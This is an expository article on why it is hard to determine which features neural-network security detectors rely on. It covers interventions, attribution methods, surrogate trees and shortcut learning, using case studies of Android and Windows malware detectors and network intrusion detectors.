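# Why it is hard to determine what a neural network relies on: feature extraction, attribution and the auditing of changing models

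## What does it mean for a model to rely on a feature?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of categories. In machine learning, developers train a model on examples instead of writing the rule for this assignment by hand. They collect examples whose correct answers, or labels, they already have, and a training procedure adjusts the numbers inside the model, its weights, until its outputs match most of the labels. The developers then measure accuracy on held-out examples, usually a random share of the same collection. A neural network is a model built from layers. Each layer turns one list of numbers into another, its activations, and the last layer gives the output. A large network has many millions of weights, and a developer can print them all and still not know which properties of the input determine the output.

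Security researchers train classifiers as detectors, which label files, code or network traffic as malicious, vulnerable or benign. Malware classifiers take programs or apps as input, intrusion detectors flag attacks in records of network traffic, and vulnerability finders flag security flaws in source code, often a single function at a time. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (Arp, Quiring and colleagues, 2020), a survey of pitfalls, covers all three and notes that security researchers typically use such models as black boxes.

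### Input features and internal features

A malware detector for Android phones is a convenient first example because a person can read its inputs. *Drebin* (Arp, Spreitzenbarth and colleagues, 2014) describes software that scans an app without running it and collects eight sets of text strings. These include the permissions the app requests, such as SEND_SMS for sending text messages, and the calls in its code to Android system functions (API calls), such as getDeviceId. Each distinct string found in the collection of apps has its own position in a vector of roughly 545,000 positions. An app's vector has a 1 for each string the app contains and a 0 everywhere else. The sample vector in *Yes, Machine Learning Can Be More Secure!* (2017) has a 0 for SEND_SMS and a 1 for getDeviceId.

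Training gives each string s a weight w_s. An app's score is the sum of the weights of the strings it contains, and Drebin labels the app malicious if the score exceeds a threshold. In a test on 123,453 applications and 5,560 malware samples, Drebin detected 94% of the malware at a false-positive rate of 1%.

Each position in the Drebin vector is an input feature, meaning one entry of the data given to a model. For other detectors, an input feature may be a byte of a file or the length of a network packet. An internal feature is a property of the input that a network represents in its activations, and researchers usually look for it as a direction. Under the linear representation hypothesis, as set out in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a layer's activations are approximately a sum of directions, each multiplied by how strongly its property is present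 in the input. No single entry of the Drebin vector stands for "runs up charges by text message", but a network with several layers above that vector could form such a property by combining many entries. Drebin has no layers between input and score, so it has no internal features.

### Four claims about a property

Suppose somebody has trained a neural network to flag Android malware, and an observer suspects that the ability to send text messages has something to do with its verdicts. The suspicion could mean any of the following:

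- The property correlates with the label. Apps that can send text messages are malware more often than other apps are.
- An observer can read the property from the activations. A probe, which is a simple classifier trained on the network's activations, predicts correctly whether an app can send text messages.
- The output depends on the property. Change the property, and the score changes.
- The property explains how the network computes its output. Some layer forms an internal feature for it, later layers use that feature in a stated way, and this account predicts the effect of changes that nobody used in working it out.

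People often cite evidence for one of these claims in support of another. Correlation is a property of the data, so an analyst can establish it without a model. *Bias in the Shadows* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) ranks the fields of packets in encrypted network traffic by how much information each carries about the label. It treats a high rank as necessary but not sufficient for a model to be exploiting the field. A high rank may not even be necessary if each field is scored separately. Suppose the label is 1 exactly when two independent fair coin flips differ. Neither flip alone carries any information about the label, yet a perfect classifier has to use both.

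Reading a property from the activations is also only weak evidence that the network relies on it, because a network can carry information that its later layers do not use. Shi and colleagues grade claims about internal features on six levels. The lowest requires only that some procedure estimate the property from the activations better than a guess made without them, and the two highest require causal use and a faithful account of the mechanism. They warn that the levels do not form a chain in which each implies the next.

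### Reliance as the result of an intervention

From here on, saying that a model relies on a feature means that changing the feature, with the rest held fixed, changes the model's output. This deliberate change is called an intervention. An experimenter can intervene on an input feature by editing one entry of the input, or on an internal feature by editing the activations along its direction. In Drebin, the weights give the effect directly, since deleting the string s from the vector lowers the score by exactly w_s. A deep network has no comparable list of weights that gives each feature's effect.

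*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) gives this definition a causal basis by treating an algorithm's inputs as causes of its output. It separates an object's true properties from the numbers fed into the algorithm, so we don't need to know what causes what in the outside world. This separation matters in practice for Android apps. One of Drebin's eight feature sets lists the permissions that an app both requests and uses, which Drebin works out from the API calls. Deleting a call from the app may therefore change several entries of the vector, while editing the vector directly can change just one. Both experiments are legitimate but may give different results, so anyone reporting reliance should specify which one they mean.

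### Three models that agree on every training input

The smallest case that shows the difficulty has two input features. Let x1 be 1 if an app requests the permission SEND_SMS, and let x2 be 1 if its code calls the function that sends a text message. Suppose that in the training data x1 always equals x2, both equal 1 for half of the apps, and exactly those apps are malware. We can compare three models: one computes x1, one computes x2, and one computes their average.

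| Input (x1, x2) | Occurs in the training data | Model computing x1 | Model computing x2 | Model computing (x1 + x2)/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | yes | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (1, 1) | yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | no | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| (0, 1) | no | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |

All three are right on every training example and every held-out example from the same source, because x1 = x2 in all of them. Accuracy therefore cannot distinguish them, however large the test set. Changing x1 alone does, since setting x1 to 0 in the input (1, 1) gives outputs of 0, 1 and 0.5.

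Janzing and colleagues use the model that computes x1 as their example. Its output does not depend on x2, even though x2 correlates perfectly with the label and can be read from the activations on every training input, since whatever encodes x1 also encodes x2. Observing that x2 = 1 is different from setting it to 1. The average output is 1/2 over the whole data set and 1 among apps that happen to have x2 = 1, but if an experimenter sets x2 to 1 in every app and leaves x1 alone, the average stays at 1/2.

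Attribution methods can credit a feature that the model does not use. An attribution is a score for a feature's share in one output, or in a model's outputs overall. In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) trained a linear model on health records of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist size. Although they left out body mass index, one common attribution method still gave it some of the credit because it correlates with inputs the model does use. Chen and colleagues do not regard this as an error in every setting. A biologist who wants to know which genes matter may prefer scores that reflect correlations in the data, whereas a loan applicant who wants to know what to change needs scores that reflect what the model uses.

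A surrogate model is a simple model, such as a small decision tree, fitted to imitate a complex one. Its fidelity is how often the two give the same output. A tree that tests only x2 has perfect fidelity on the training data to the model that computes x1, even though it tests the wrong feature.

### How far the definition reaches

Whether a model appears to rely on a feature can depend on the starting input and on which output is measured. Suppose a detector labels an app malicious when its score, the average of x1 and x2, is at least 0.5. Starting from (1, 1), removing either feature lowers the score but doesn't change the label, so an experimenter who looked only at labels would conclude that neither feature matters. Starting from (0, 0), adding either feature changes the label to malicious. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) therefore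 frames the question as what the model outputs for one example as feature j moves within a given distance of its current value.

A more serious objection is that scrambling a feature creates the inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1), which the training data never contained. When two features are correlated, the real examples lie close to a diagonal, but scrambling one feature scatters the test points over the whole square. According to *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation* (2019), random forests and neural networks must extrapolate at the points far from real examples, and the scores therefore overstate the importance of correlated features. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (2026) proposes ways to restrict the changes so that the altered inputs stay close to the distribution of real ones.

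In the two-feature case, though, restricting the test strictly to observed combinations would leave nothing to change. Given x2, only one value of x1 ever occurs, so all three models would score zero for both features. That score measures what x1 adds once x2 is known, which is useful for studying the data but doesn't distinguish the models. For a detector, the unrestricted test is the better definition because an attacker can submit unusual inputs, and can easily write an app that requests a permission and never uses it. Drebin collects critical API calls partly because a call without the matching permission may indicate an exploit that bypasses the permission system. Still, the extrapolation argument shows that a large score from scrambled inputs describes the model's behaviour on combinations it was not trained on, and may not reveal much about its behaviour on ordinary apps.

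### Equally accurate models, and shortcuts

The three models belong to a larger family, since the formula w·x1 + (1 − w)·x2 fits the training data perfectly for any number w. In *All Models are Wrong, but Many are Useful*, Fisher, Rudin and Dominici (2018) study sets of models with nearly equal accuracy under the name Rashomon sets, after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. They measure a model's reliance on a feature by swapping in values of that feature from other examples and dividing the model's new average error by its old one. They then report the lowest and highest reliance in the set. Here the old error is zero, so the ratio is undefined, but we can still calculate the increase in error. Swapping x1 raises the average squared error from 0 to w²/2, which is 1/2 for the model computing x1, 1/8 for the average and 0 for the model computing x2.

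Training procedures pick more or less arbitrarily among models that perform equally well on held-out data. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) retrained models for images, medical scans, language and health records while varying details such as the random seed, which fixes the random choices made during training. Held-out accuracy stayed the same, but behaviour on specially designed test inputs varied from one copy to the next instead of getting uniformly worse. The method in *Predicting is not Understanding* (2022) deliberately trains several models that perform alike on familiar data and differently elsewhere, and uses the number it finds as a sign of how far the task is from having a unique solution.

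A network can fit its training data by relying on a shortcut, a property that predicts the label in that data but is unrelated to the intended task. In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The object's shape, the number of white pixels (the moons were smaller) and the object's position in the frame all predicted the label. The network had learned to use position, and its accuracy fell to chance when the experimenters moved the objects. The paper also describes a pneumonia classifier that recognised which hospital an X-ray came from, partly by a metal token on the scan, and made reasonably good predictions from that hospital's pneumonia rate alone.

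Arp and colleagues describe an intrusion detector trained on data in which most attacks come from one region of the network. It may learn to detect a range of IP addresses rather than attacks. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (2024) shows that a simple classifier scores high at finding vulnerabilities when it receives only the counts of words in the code and no information about what the program does. More elaborate detectors may rely on something better than word counts, but their high scores are not evidence that they do.

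Whether a feature counts as a shortcut depends on the task as well as the model. Arp and colleagues note that a correlation that is spurious in one setting may be a valid signal in another, and they advise developers to write down the objective beforehand. An intervention can show that a detector relies on an address range, but someone still has to decide whether that reliance is appropriate for the task.

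### Who asks, and what they would do with the answer

An analyst who handles alerts asks about one output at a time. To help this analyst, Drebin turns the highest-weighted strings of a flagged app into short sentences, such as a statement that the app uses the camera. A correct explanation helps the analyst decide where to start an investigation or dismiss the alert quickly. An explanation that names x2 when the detector relies on x1 sends the analyst to the wrong part of the code.

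Developers want to know how the model behaves in general, including on inputs they have not collected yet. If they find a shortcut, they can remove the field, gather different data or change the training. They also face concept drift, a change over time in how inputs relate to the correct labels. *Cluster Analysis and Concept Drift Detection in Malware* (Mishra and Stamp, 2025) uses the term more loosely, for any change in the data that affects accuracy, and attributes drift in malware to writers who keep modifying their programs to evade detection. The list of possible inputs also grows. *Reassessing feature-based Android malware detection in a contemporary context* (2023) reports three million distinct features of Drebin's kinds in newer apps, compared with 535,000 in the original data. Developers usually respond to such changes by retraining, which can replace a model that computes x1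 with one that computes x2 without changing the measured accuracy.

An auditor has to judge a model that somebody else built, sometimes without access to it. Fisher and colleagues had the scores from COMPAS, a proprietary system that rates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, but not the model itself. They fitted a flexible class of models to predict the scores and computed how much the accurate ones could rely on race and sex. They concluded that race, sex and likely stand-ins for them were probably not the dominant factors. This conclusion holds only if at least one accurate model in their class relies on those features as much as COMPAS does. An auditor who can run the model on chosen inputs can learn much more about it. In the two-feature case, a single query at (1, 0) is enough to tell all three models apart.

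## Why are the features of security models hard to read?

In the two-feature example, learning that a detector relies on x1 is useful because x1 stands for a permission with a name and a documented purpose. The entries in most detectors' inputs mean much less. Even if an attribution method's scores always matched the effect of changing one entry, what an analyst could learn from a high score would still depend on what the entry stood for.

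### From named properties to raw bytes

Drebin's entries are the easiest to read. A high score on getDeviceId means the app contains a call that reads the phone's identifier, and the analyst can search the code for that call. The analyst cannot tell from the score why the app reads the identifier, since advertising software and spyware can both make the call.

Windows programs are portable executable (PE) files, which consist of headers describing the file, followed by sections that hold code, data and resources such as icons. *EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) released features from 1.1 million such files for training malware detectors. The raw features are readable text, such as a list of the functions that a file imports from Windows libraries, but a model needs a vector of fixed length. EMBER's code therefore uses feature hashing. It writes each imported function as a string such as kernel32.dll:CreateFileMappingA.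 A hash function, which turns any string into a number in a repeatable but arbitrary way, then assigns the string to one of 1,024 bins. In the simplest version, each entry of the vector counts how many of the file's imports fall in the corresponding bin.

Suppose the training files import 10,000 distinct functions. Each of the 1,024 bins then represents about ten functions on average. The chance that a given function has a bin to itself is (1,023/1,024)^9,999, or about 0.00006, so on average fewer than one of the 10,000 functions has its own bin. An analyst who sees a high score on bin 317 can't tell which of about ten functions it reflects.

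An analyst who has the file can usually find the import that filled bin 317, because the raw features list everything the file imports and few imports share a bin. The sample file that Anderson and Roth print has 41 imports, and the chance that a particular one shares its bin with any of the others is only about 4%. But the model learned how to treat the bin from all ten functions. If one of them is common in malware and this file imports a harmless one, the harmless function gets the same score. Swapping the two within the same library would leave all 1,024 entries unchanged, so as far as these entries go, the model relies on the bin and not on either function. Practical implementations often also give each name a plus or minus sign, so two imports in one bin can cancel out.

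EMBER is still in use. *A Unified Evaluation of Learning-Based Similarity Techniques for Malware Detection* (2026) works with its files, which predate 2018, and *EMBER2024* (2025) adds an updated vector format and more than 3.2 million files.

Other detectors take sequences of opcodes, the parts of machine instructions that name an operation, such as move, compare or call. Arp and colleagues test one of these, OPSEQS, alongside Drebin. From a high score on "compare, jump, move, call", an analyst learns that this pattern occurs in the code. If the detector drops the operands, which specify what each instruction acts on, the analyst can't tell from the score which function the program calls. Ordinary programs are also full of these operations.

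Some networks read a file's raw bytes. Raff, Barker and colleagues (2017), in *Malware Detection by Eating a Whole EXE*, built MalConv, which can process files of more than two million bytes. The meaning of a byte depends on which part of the file it is in. The value 65 can be the letter A in text, an instruction in 32-bit code or a shade of colour in an icon. Knowing the byte's numerical position doesn't help much, because a programmer can arrange the contents of a PE file in almost any order as long as the pointers still match. Byte 40,000 of one file may have nothing to do with byte 40,000 of the next. An analyst can therefore learn almost nothing from a high attribution score on a single byte until somebody works out what that part of the file is for.

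MalConv applies 128 filters to a file in steps of 500 bytes and keeps only each filter's strongest response. An analyst can therefore trace a verdict to at most 128 regions of 500 bytes, or up to 64,000 bytes in total. Raff and colleagues matched the regions from 224 files to the parts of the PE format and found that about 60% lay in the header and about 14% in the main code sections. These shares show which parts of a file affect the verdict, but not which header fields matter, because a single header region can include a time stamp, a linker version and the size of the code.

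*Activation Analysis of a Byte-Based Deep Neural Network for Malware Classification* (2019) tries to close this gap by parsing and disassembling, where possible, the parts of a file that such a network responds to. Researchers are still building byte-based detectors, and *Bytes to Threats* (2026) traces their development from MalConv to transformers, the type of network behind language models.

### What a file contains and what the program does

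All of these representations come from static analysis, which inspects a file without running it, so a property of the file may have nothing to do with what the program does. Arp and colleagues measured how much this can matter in a related task, identifying programmers by their coding style. They used 1,632 files containing solutions by 204 programmers to the same eight competition problems. Many competitors paste a personal template into every file, whether or not the solution uses it. Removing unused code from the test files reduced the accuracy of two published methods by 48%, so both methods relied heavily on code that never runs. When Arp and colleagues also removed it from the training files and retrained, accuracy was only 6% and 7% below the original.

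Malware writers deliberately make features harder to read. They obfuscate code, rewriting it to obscure its purpose without changing its behaviour. They also use packers, which compress or encrypt most of a program and restore it when it runs, so a static detector receives mostly scrambled data. Many legitimate developers also pack their software, but according to Raff and colleagues, many models learn to equate "packed" with "malicious". In MalConv, regions in UPX1, the section where a popular packer stores its data, counted towards "malicious" in some cases and "benign" in others. Raff and colleagues take this as a sign that the network may not simply treat packed files as malicious. An analyst still cannot interpret a highlighted region in that section without unpacking the file.

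Running a program in a controlled environment records its behaviour more directly, but some malware detects the environment and behaves differently there. The environment may also differ from the machines the malware was written for.

Attackers can also change features that have no effect on the program. Windows ignores section names when it loads a file, so an attacker can freely rename UPX1. If a feature is an exact byte sequence, changing one of its bytes removes it. A correct explanation of why a detector flagged last year's malware may therefore refer to a property that this year's malware no longer has.

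### Labels from antivirus votes

Almost anyone can tell whether a picture shows a moon, but Raff and colleagues cite a figure of more than ten hours for an expert to characterise a single program. Nobody labels a million programs by hand at that rate, so researchers use VirusTotal, a service that collects the verdicts of many antivirus products on each file. EMBER labels a file malicious if more than 40 vendors flag it and benign if none does. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018), a study of how researchers evaluate Android malware detectors, requires four detections for malware and none for benign apps. It excludes the apps in between, about 13% of the collection it draws on.

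A detector trained on such labels learns to predict how antivirus products vote on files where the votes are fairly clear. Anderson and Roth call EMBER a relatively easy dataset for this reason. If many antivirus products treat packing as suspicious, a detector can score well by relying on packing. A correct attribution will show that reliance, but an analyst cannot learn from it whether the packed program is harmful. The votes also change as vendors learn more about a file, and Pendlebury and colleagues cite evidence that the votes take about a year to settle.

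### How datasets create shortcuts

Benign and malicious files usually come from different places. Researchers often take benign programs from a fresh Windows installation and malware from a public archive. Raff and colleagues report that models trained on such data learned to recognise files from Microsoft rather than benign files, and failed on files from an antivirus company. But models trained on the company's files worked on the public data.

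Arp and colleagues found a similar split in AndroZoo, a collection of more than 11 million Android apps at the time. About 80% of its apps come from Google Play, but an app flagged by at least ten antivirus products has a 70% chance of coming from a Chinese market. They combined 10,000 benign apps from Google Play with 1,000 malicious apps from Chinese markets, then repeated the experiment with 1,000 malicious apps from Google Play. Drebin's recall, the share of malware it catches, fell from 96.4% to 84.6%, while its accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. One of Drebin's five features that counted most towards "benign" was the web address play.google.com. OPSEQS's recall fell further, from 88.3% to 73.4%, but its features are sequences of opcodes, which have no names from which a reader could tell why.

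Detectors also do worse on apps newer than those they were trained on. Researchers usually split their apps at random, so the detector trains on some apps that are newer than those in the test. Pendlebury and colleagues compared this with a realistic order, training on apps from 2014 and testing on apps from 2015 and 2016. They used 129,728 apps, about 10% of them malware, and measured the F1 score, which combines recall with the share of alarms that are correct and has a maximum of 1. With the realistic order, Drebin's score fell from 0.91 to 0.58, and the score of MaMaDroid, which classifies apps by which functions call which others, fell from 0.83 to 0.32. MaMaDroid had scored 0.97 under conditions close to its original evaluation, with a random split and 90% malware.

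These falls show that random splits overstate performance, but they don't identify the cause. A detector may fail on newer apps because it relied on a shortcut, or on real malicious behaviour that has since changed. Liu, Tantithamthavorn and colleagues (2022) separated these possibilities more clearly in *Explainable AI for Android Malware Detection*. From a collection of 165,000 apps, they built datasets with 3,000 malicious and 3,000 benign apps for each year used. Drebin reached 92.4% accuracy when both classes covered 2010 to 2020, and 99.3% when the malware came from 2010–2012 and the benign apps from 2018–2020. A detector trained on this second dataset was only 14% accurate when tested on recent malware and old benign apps. Guessing would have given 50%, so the detector had learned to recognise signs of an app's age, which were linked to the opposite class in this test.

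Because Drebin is linear, Liu and colleagues could read which features were responsible. The scores below are each feature's average contribution to the class it favours.

| Feature | Change in Android | Recent malware, old benign apps | Old malware, recent benign apps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google's advertising component | added 2013 | 0.59 towards malicious | 0.92 towards benign |
| Permission to read external storage | added 2012 | 1.13 towards malicious | 0.54 towards benign |
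| getDeviceId | deprecated 2017 | 0.05 towards benign | 0.44 towards malicious |
| HttpPost, which sends data to a server | deprecated 2015 | 0.10 towards benign | 0.38 towards malicious |

The reversed dataset shows that the age of the apps was enough to produce these scores. An analyst who saw only the last column might still find the explanation convincing, because malware plausibly reads the phone's identifier and sends data to a server. Even with matched dates, 83% of the malware had a withdrawn or deprecated feature among its ten most important ones, but some of these features may reflect what the malware does rather than just its age.

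Liu and colleagues reviewed 30 studies from 2014 to 2020 and found that 29 did not use a realistic design. Arp and colleagues examined 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that 90% used data that was at least partly unrepresentative. Researchers now have better ways to test models. EMBER2024 includes a separate set of malware that evades detection, and the extended version of *TESSERACT* (2024) adds evaluations over chosen periods and finds that even retrained classifiers may not perform consistently over time. But a larger or newer collection does not remove a shortcut if its benign and malicious files still differ in source or age.

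### What experts made of the explanations

If a shortcut can look convincing, someone has to judge whether an explanation makes sense, and few people can. At ten hours per file, one expert would need more than a year of full-time work to fully analyze the 224 programs in the MalConv study. For *SoK*, a survey of explainability in security analytics, Bhusal, Veerabhadran and colleagues (2023) took the unusual step of showing the output of several attribution methods to security experts with more than ten years' experience, though only one for each type of data.

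A small neural network trained on 135 named features detected malicious PDF documents with 99.6% accuracy. Eight attribution methods each produced a list of the ten most important features. The expert said at once that they would use only the two methods that ranked the average position of images first, followed by the maximum and minimum positions. But neither method's list includes counts of JavaScript code, which Bhusal and colleagues took as key signs of a malicious PDF. The expert was also interested in one unfamiliar feature, a property of the author field, and wanted an explanation and real examples of where it had helped.

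The second study used system logs from a cluster of 200 machines. The logs contain 29 kinds of event, and a network called DeepLog predicts each event from the ten before it, treating a surprising event as an anomaly. For one flagged sequence, three methods gave the greatest weight to event 4, a routine notice that a machine is receiving a block of data. Three others chose event 10, which records a process terminating. The expert, who knew the dataset but not the explanation methods, said that event 10 should have come first and that event 4 should not have appeared. The expert also asked how certain each method's result was, having no other way to choose between the methods.

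The inputs in both studies had readable names, but the experts still found the explanations hard to act on. Their judgements also measured how well each explanation fitted their own knowledge, rather than whether it described the network. If a detector relies on play.google.com, a faithful explanation should look wrong to an expert, so choosing the method whose output looks most sensible would hide the fault.

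### Would a readable model be better?

Cynthia Rudin, who worked with Fisher and Dominici on Rashomon sets, argues that developers should use interpretable models for high-stakes decisions, such as short decision trees that people can read directly, rather than use black boxes and then try to explain them. Her first reason is that an explanation of a black box is wrong for some inputs, and its user may not know which, unless it matches the black box on every input, in which case the black box is unnecessary. She also disputes that readable models are usually less accurate. When the features are meaningful, simple models often perform about as well as complex ones, and if many different models are almost equally accurate, there is a good chance that a readable one is among them.

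Some security results support her. Arp and colleagues compared VulDeePecker, a neural network that looks for vulnerabilities in source code, with a linear model that uses sequences of three tokens (words or symbols of code). At a false alarm rate of 2.9%, the linear model found 96.3% of the vulnerable snippets and the network found 81.8%, although the network had 18 times as many parameters. But the data make this a weak test of whether simple models are good enough for the task. The data preparation cuts each snippet to 50 tokens and replaces numbers with placeholders, so some inputs lack the information needed to tell whether data will fit into the memory set aside for it. High scores on such snippets suggest that both models were using something other than the vulnerability.

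Bhusal and colleagues argue that patterns in raw security data, such as system logs, are often too complex for a readable model, and that deep networks often perform better on them. MalConv, a deep network, offers some evidence for this. After training on two million files, it was 94.0% accurate on test files from a different source, compared with 82.6% for a simpler model based on short byte sequences. On files from the same source as the training data, the simpler model was slightly more accurate, 91.6% to 90.9%, so testing only on those files would not have shown MalConv's advantage.

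Rudin's argument also depends on having meaningful features. A linear model with one weight for each byte position would be simple but useless to an analyst, because a position has no fixed meaning. Experts would first have to build readable features and keep updating them as attackers change their methods. This work can improve performance. Anderson and Roth found that decision trees trained on EMBER's features outperformed MalConv, but their model combines many trees and uses hashed entries, so it is not readable in Rudin's sense either.

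A readable model can still rely on shortcuts. The Adobe Malware Classifier was a decision tree with only seven named features, including the size of the debug data and the number of sections. Anderson and Roth repeat a suggestion that it had largely learned to separate Windows' own files from all others, and the classifier raised a very large number of false alarms on their test set.

Drebin comes close to what Rudin recommends. Its weights give each string's effect directly, so researchers could spot play.google.com and the features that switched between indicating malware and indicating benign apps with age. But the weight of getDeviceId doesn't show whether the detector learned to associate the call with spying or with old apps, and researchers needed a second dataset to find out. When a permission and a call always occur together, as x1 and x2 did, the data do not determine how the weight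 is divided between them. The weight is also the same whether the app makes the call every minute or contains it in code that never runs.

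## What did published network detectors turn out to rely on?

Few detectors for network traffic are as readable as Drebin, so researchers often fit a readable surrogate to the detector and study that. Jacobs, Beltiukov and colleagues (2022), in *AI/ML for Network Security*, built a tool called Trustee to do this and tried it on seven published applications of machine learning to networks. They then tested what the surrogates suggested by altering the traffic. In the first case below, the surrogate matched every decision the detector made but misrepresented what the detector needed.

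### How Trustee fits a tree

Trustee needs a dataset, usually the detector's training data, and a way to query the detector. It starts by querying the detector for its output on every example. These outputs replace the original labels, since the aim is to imitate the detector, including its mistakes. Trustee then repeats three steps:

1. It draws a random sample of the data (Jacobs and colleagues suggest 30%) and splits it into a training part and a test part.
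2. It fits a decision tree to the training part.
3. It finds the test examples on which the tree and the detector disagree, and adds them to the data again with the detector's outputs, so that later trees are more likely to train on them.

After a set number of rounds, typically 50, it keeps the tree with the highest fidelity. For classifiers, Jacobs and colleagues measure fidelity as the tree's F1 score, treating the detector's outputs as the correct answers.

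This tree may be far too large to read. Each path from its root to a leaf is a rule, and Trustee ranks the rules by how many examples each one covers and keeps only the top k. A user who wants more detail can choose a larger k. Jacobs and colleagues argue that the discarded rules mostly reflect peculiarities of the training data. But this pruning can remove a rare attack from the tree unless the analyst first balances the data.

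Because each tree depends on random samples, Trustee repeats the whole procedure, typically ten times, and outputs the tree that agrees most often with the others. In 50 trial runs without this step, most trees agreed closely, but a few agreed with the rest on only about 80% of inputs. Trustee compares only the trees' outputs, so trees that agree may still test different features, such as x1 and x2 in the two-feature example.

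Trustee also reports which features the tree uses, how many examples follow each path and the range of values each feature takes. A tree with very few features may reveal a shortcut, or it may mean that the task is simple enough to need no machine learning. Deciding between these explanations takes an expert who knows the protocols and how the data was collected.

### A perfect surrogate for a VPN detector

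A virtual private network (VPN) carries a user's traffic through an encrypted tunnel. A convolutional neural network from 2017 separates VPN traffic from other traffic using each of the first 784 bytes of a session as a feature. Its reported precision and recall were at least 99.9% for both classes. Jacobs and colleagues extracted a decision tree from the network with only three tests, on bytes 49, 43 and 47, and the tree reproduced every decision the network made on the test cases.

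An expert has to know the file format to interpret those numbers. The first 40 bytes, numbered 0 to 39, are metadata that the recording software adds. In the non-VPN samples, an Ethernet header comes next, starting with the hardware addresses of the receiving and sending devices. About 90% of the VPN samples have no Ethernet header, so byte 40 begins the IP header, which contains the packet's destination and handling instructions. The same position therefore holds different information in the two classes. The values below come from two samples that Jacobs and colleagues print.

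| Byte | VPN sample without an Ethernet header | Non-VPN sample |
|---|---|---|
| 43 | part of the packet's length: 56 | fourth byte of the receiver's hardware address: 0 |
| 47 | part of the fragment offset: 0 | second byte of the sender's hardware address: 172 |
| 49 | transport protocol: 17 | fourth byte of the sender's hardware address: 54 |

The tree first tests whether byte 49 is at most 17. In VPN samples, which have no Ethernet header, this byte is the protocol number, 17 for UDP or 6 for TCP, so they pass. In non-VPN samples it is part of a hardware address and can be any number from 0 to 255. Two of the machines that produced the non-VPN traffic have low values there, 13 and 2, so their samples also pass. Tests on bytes 43 and 47 correct most of the remaining errors. All these tests detect a difference in how the two sets of files were recorded, which has nothing to do with tunnelling.

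Jacobs and colleagues then changed the three bytes in the VPN test samples to match randomly chosen non-VPN samples. According to the tree, the network should have misclassified every VPN sample. Its score did not change, so they altered longer stretches of bytes.

| Bytes altered in the test data | Network's average F1 |
|---|---|
| none | 0.955 |
| 43, 47 and 49 | 0.955 |
| 32 to 63 | 0.856 |
| 0 to 63 | 0.734 |
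| 0 to 127 | 0.398 |

A surrogate with perfect fidelity can therefore rely on different features from the model, because fidelity describes only the inputs on which it was measured. The tree and the network always agreed on the original samples, but they must have disagreed on most of the altered VPN samples.

The network could do without the three bytes because the same information was available elsewhere. Byte 23, for example, is 101 in the printed VPN sample and 1 in the other. The byte belongs to the file format's link-type field, where 1 means Ethernet and 101 means bare IP packets. A network could separate most of the samples with that byte alone. Jacobs and colleagues did not test the byte separately, but they report that the network had other shortcuts just as easy to identify.

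Any test that changes only a few features at a time can miss redundant shortcuts, as happened with x1 and x2 when an experimenter looked only at labels. Suppose ten bytes carry the same signal, and a detector outputs "VPN" when at least five of them indicate it. Changing any three won't affect the output, but changing all ten will reverse it.

Larger changes reveal the dependence but are harder to interpret. Jacobs and colleagues compare the network's performance after the last alteration to a coin flip. The precision and recall they report, 0.753 and 0.555, would also be consistent with a network that put almost every sample in one class, as it might when an input is unlike anything in its training data. The experiment shows that the network relies on something in the first 128 bytes, but the other 656 may still be useful, since a network trained without the first 128 might learn to use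 them.

Even so, the tree was useful because it led Jacobs and colleagues to the missing Ethernet headers, which they might not have noticed by looking at 784 unnamed bytes.

### Heartbleed, port scans and floods

In a Heartbleed attack, the attacker sends a server a short message but overstates its length, and a vulnerable server fills its reply with data from its memory. CIC-IDS-2017, a popular dataset of simulated traffic, includes Heartbleed among its 13 kinds of attack and describes each flow, or series of packets in one connection, by 78 statistics. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, classified the flows almost perfectly. But the quarter of the data set aside for testing contained only three Heartbleed flows, compared with 680,000 from flooding attacks.

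After balancing the classes, Jacobs and colleagues extracted a tree of 899 nodes and pruned it to its top three rules. The tree's first test identified every Heartbleed flow by the length of the longest packet in the server's replies. When they removed this feature, the total time between the server's packets separated the attack almost as well. In the recordings, the attacker had never closed the connection between messages, which made this time unusually long.

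They then generated 1,000 new Heartbleed attacks with the same software but closed each connection after the server had leaked data. The packets were about as long as before, but each connection lasted much less time. The forest detected none of the new attacks.

The surrogate tree would probably have done better than the forest, because its first rule would have caught all of them if the longest packets still exceeded its threshold of about 12,000 bytes. The forest must have relied on something else that changed when the connection closed early, most likely the timing. A long reply is a real consequence of the attack, so an analyst who read only the tree could reasonably have concluded that the detector was sound.

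The third detector, nPrintML, uses 4,480 features, one for each header bit in a flow's first five packets. It had an F1 score of 0.999 on the same dataset. The tree relied on bits of the "time to live", a counter that the sender's operating system sets and each router lowers by one. The benign traffic came from inside the network and the attacks from outside. Most attacks came from a Linux machine, which starts the counter at 64, and the flooding attack came from a Windows machine, which starts it at 128.

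Binary arithmetic shows why so few bits are enough. In eight bits, 64 is 01000000 and 128 is 10000000. The first router lowers them to 63 (00111111) and 127 (01111111). The third bit from the left changes from 0 to 1 in both cases, so it can separate inside from outside. The second bit then separates the two attacking machines.

Jacobs and colleagues repeatedly removed prominent bits, including these, and retrained the model. Its F1 score was still 0.990 when only the optional fields of the TCP header were left. On traffic from a university campus, its average F1 score fell to 0.282, and it recognised none of the 1,344 denial-of-service attempts. It recognised only a few port scans, in which an attacker probes a machine for open services. Most scans in the training data consisted of a single packet, so the model could recognise them by the absence of a second, but most scanners on the campus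 network sent a second packet. The labels for this test came from another intrusion detection system's alerts and may contain errors, but errors are unlikely to explain so large a fall.

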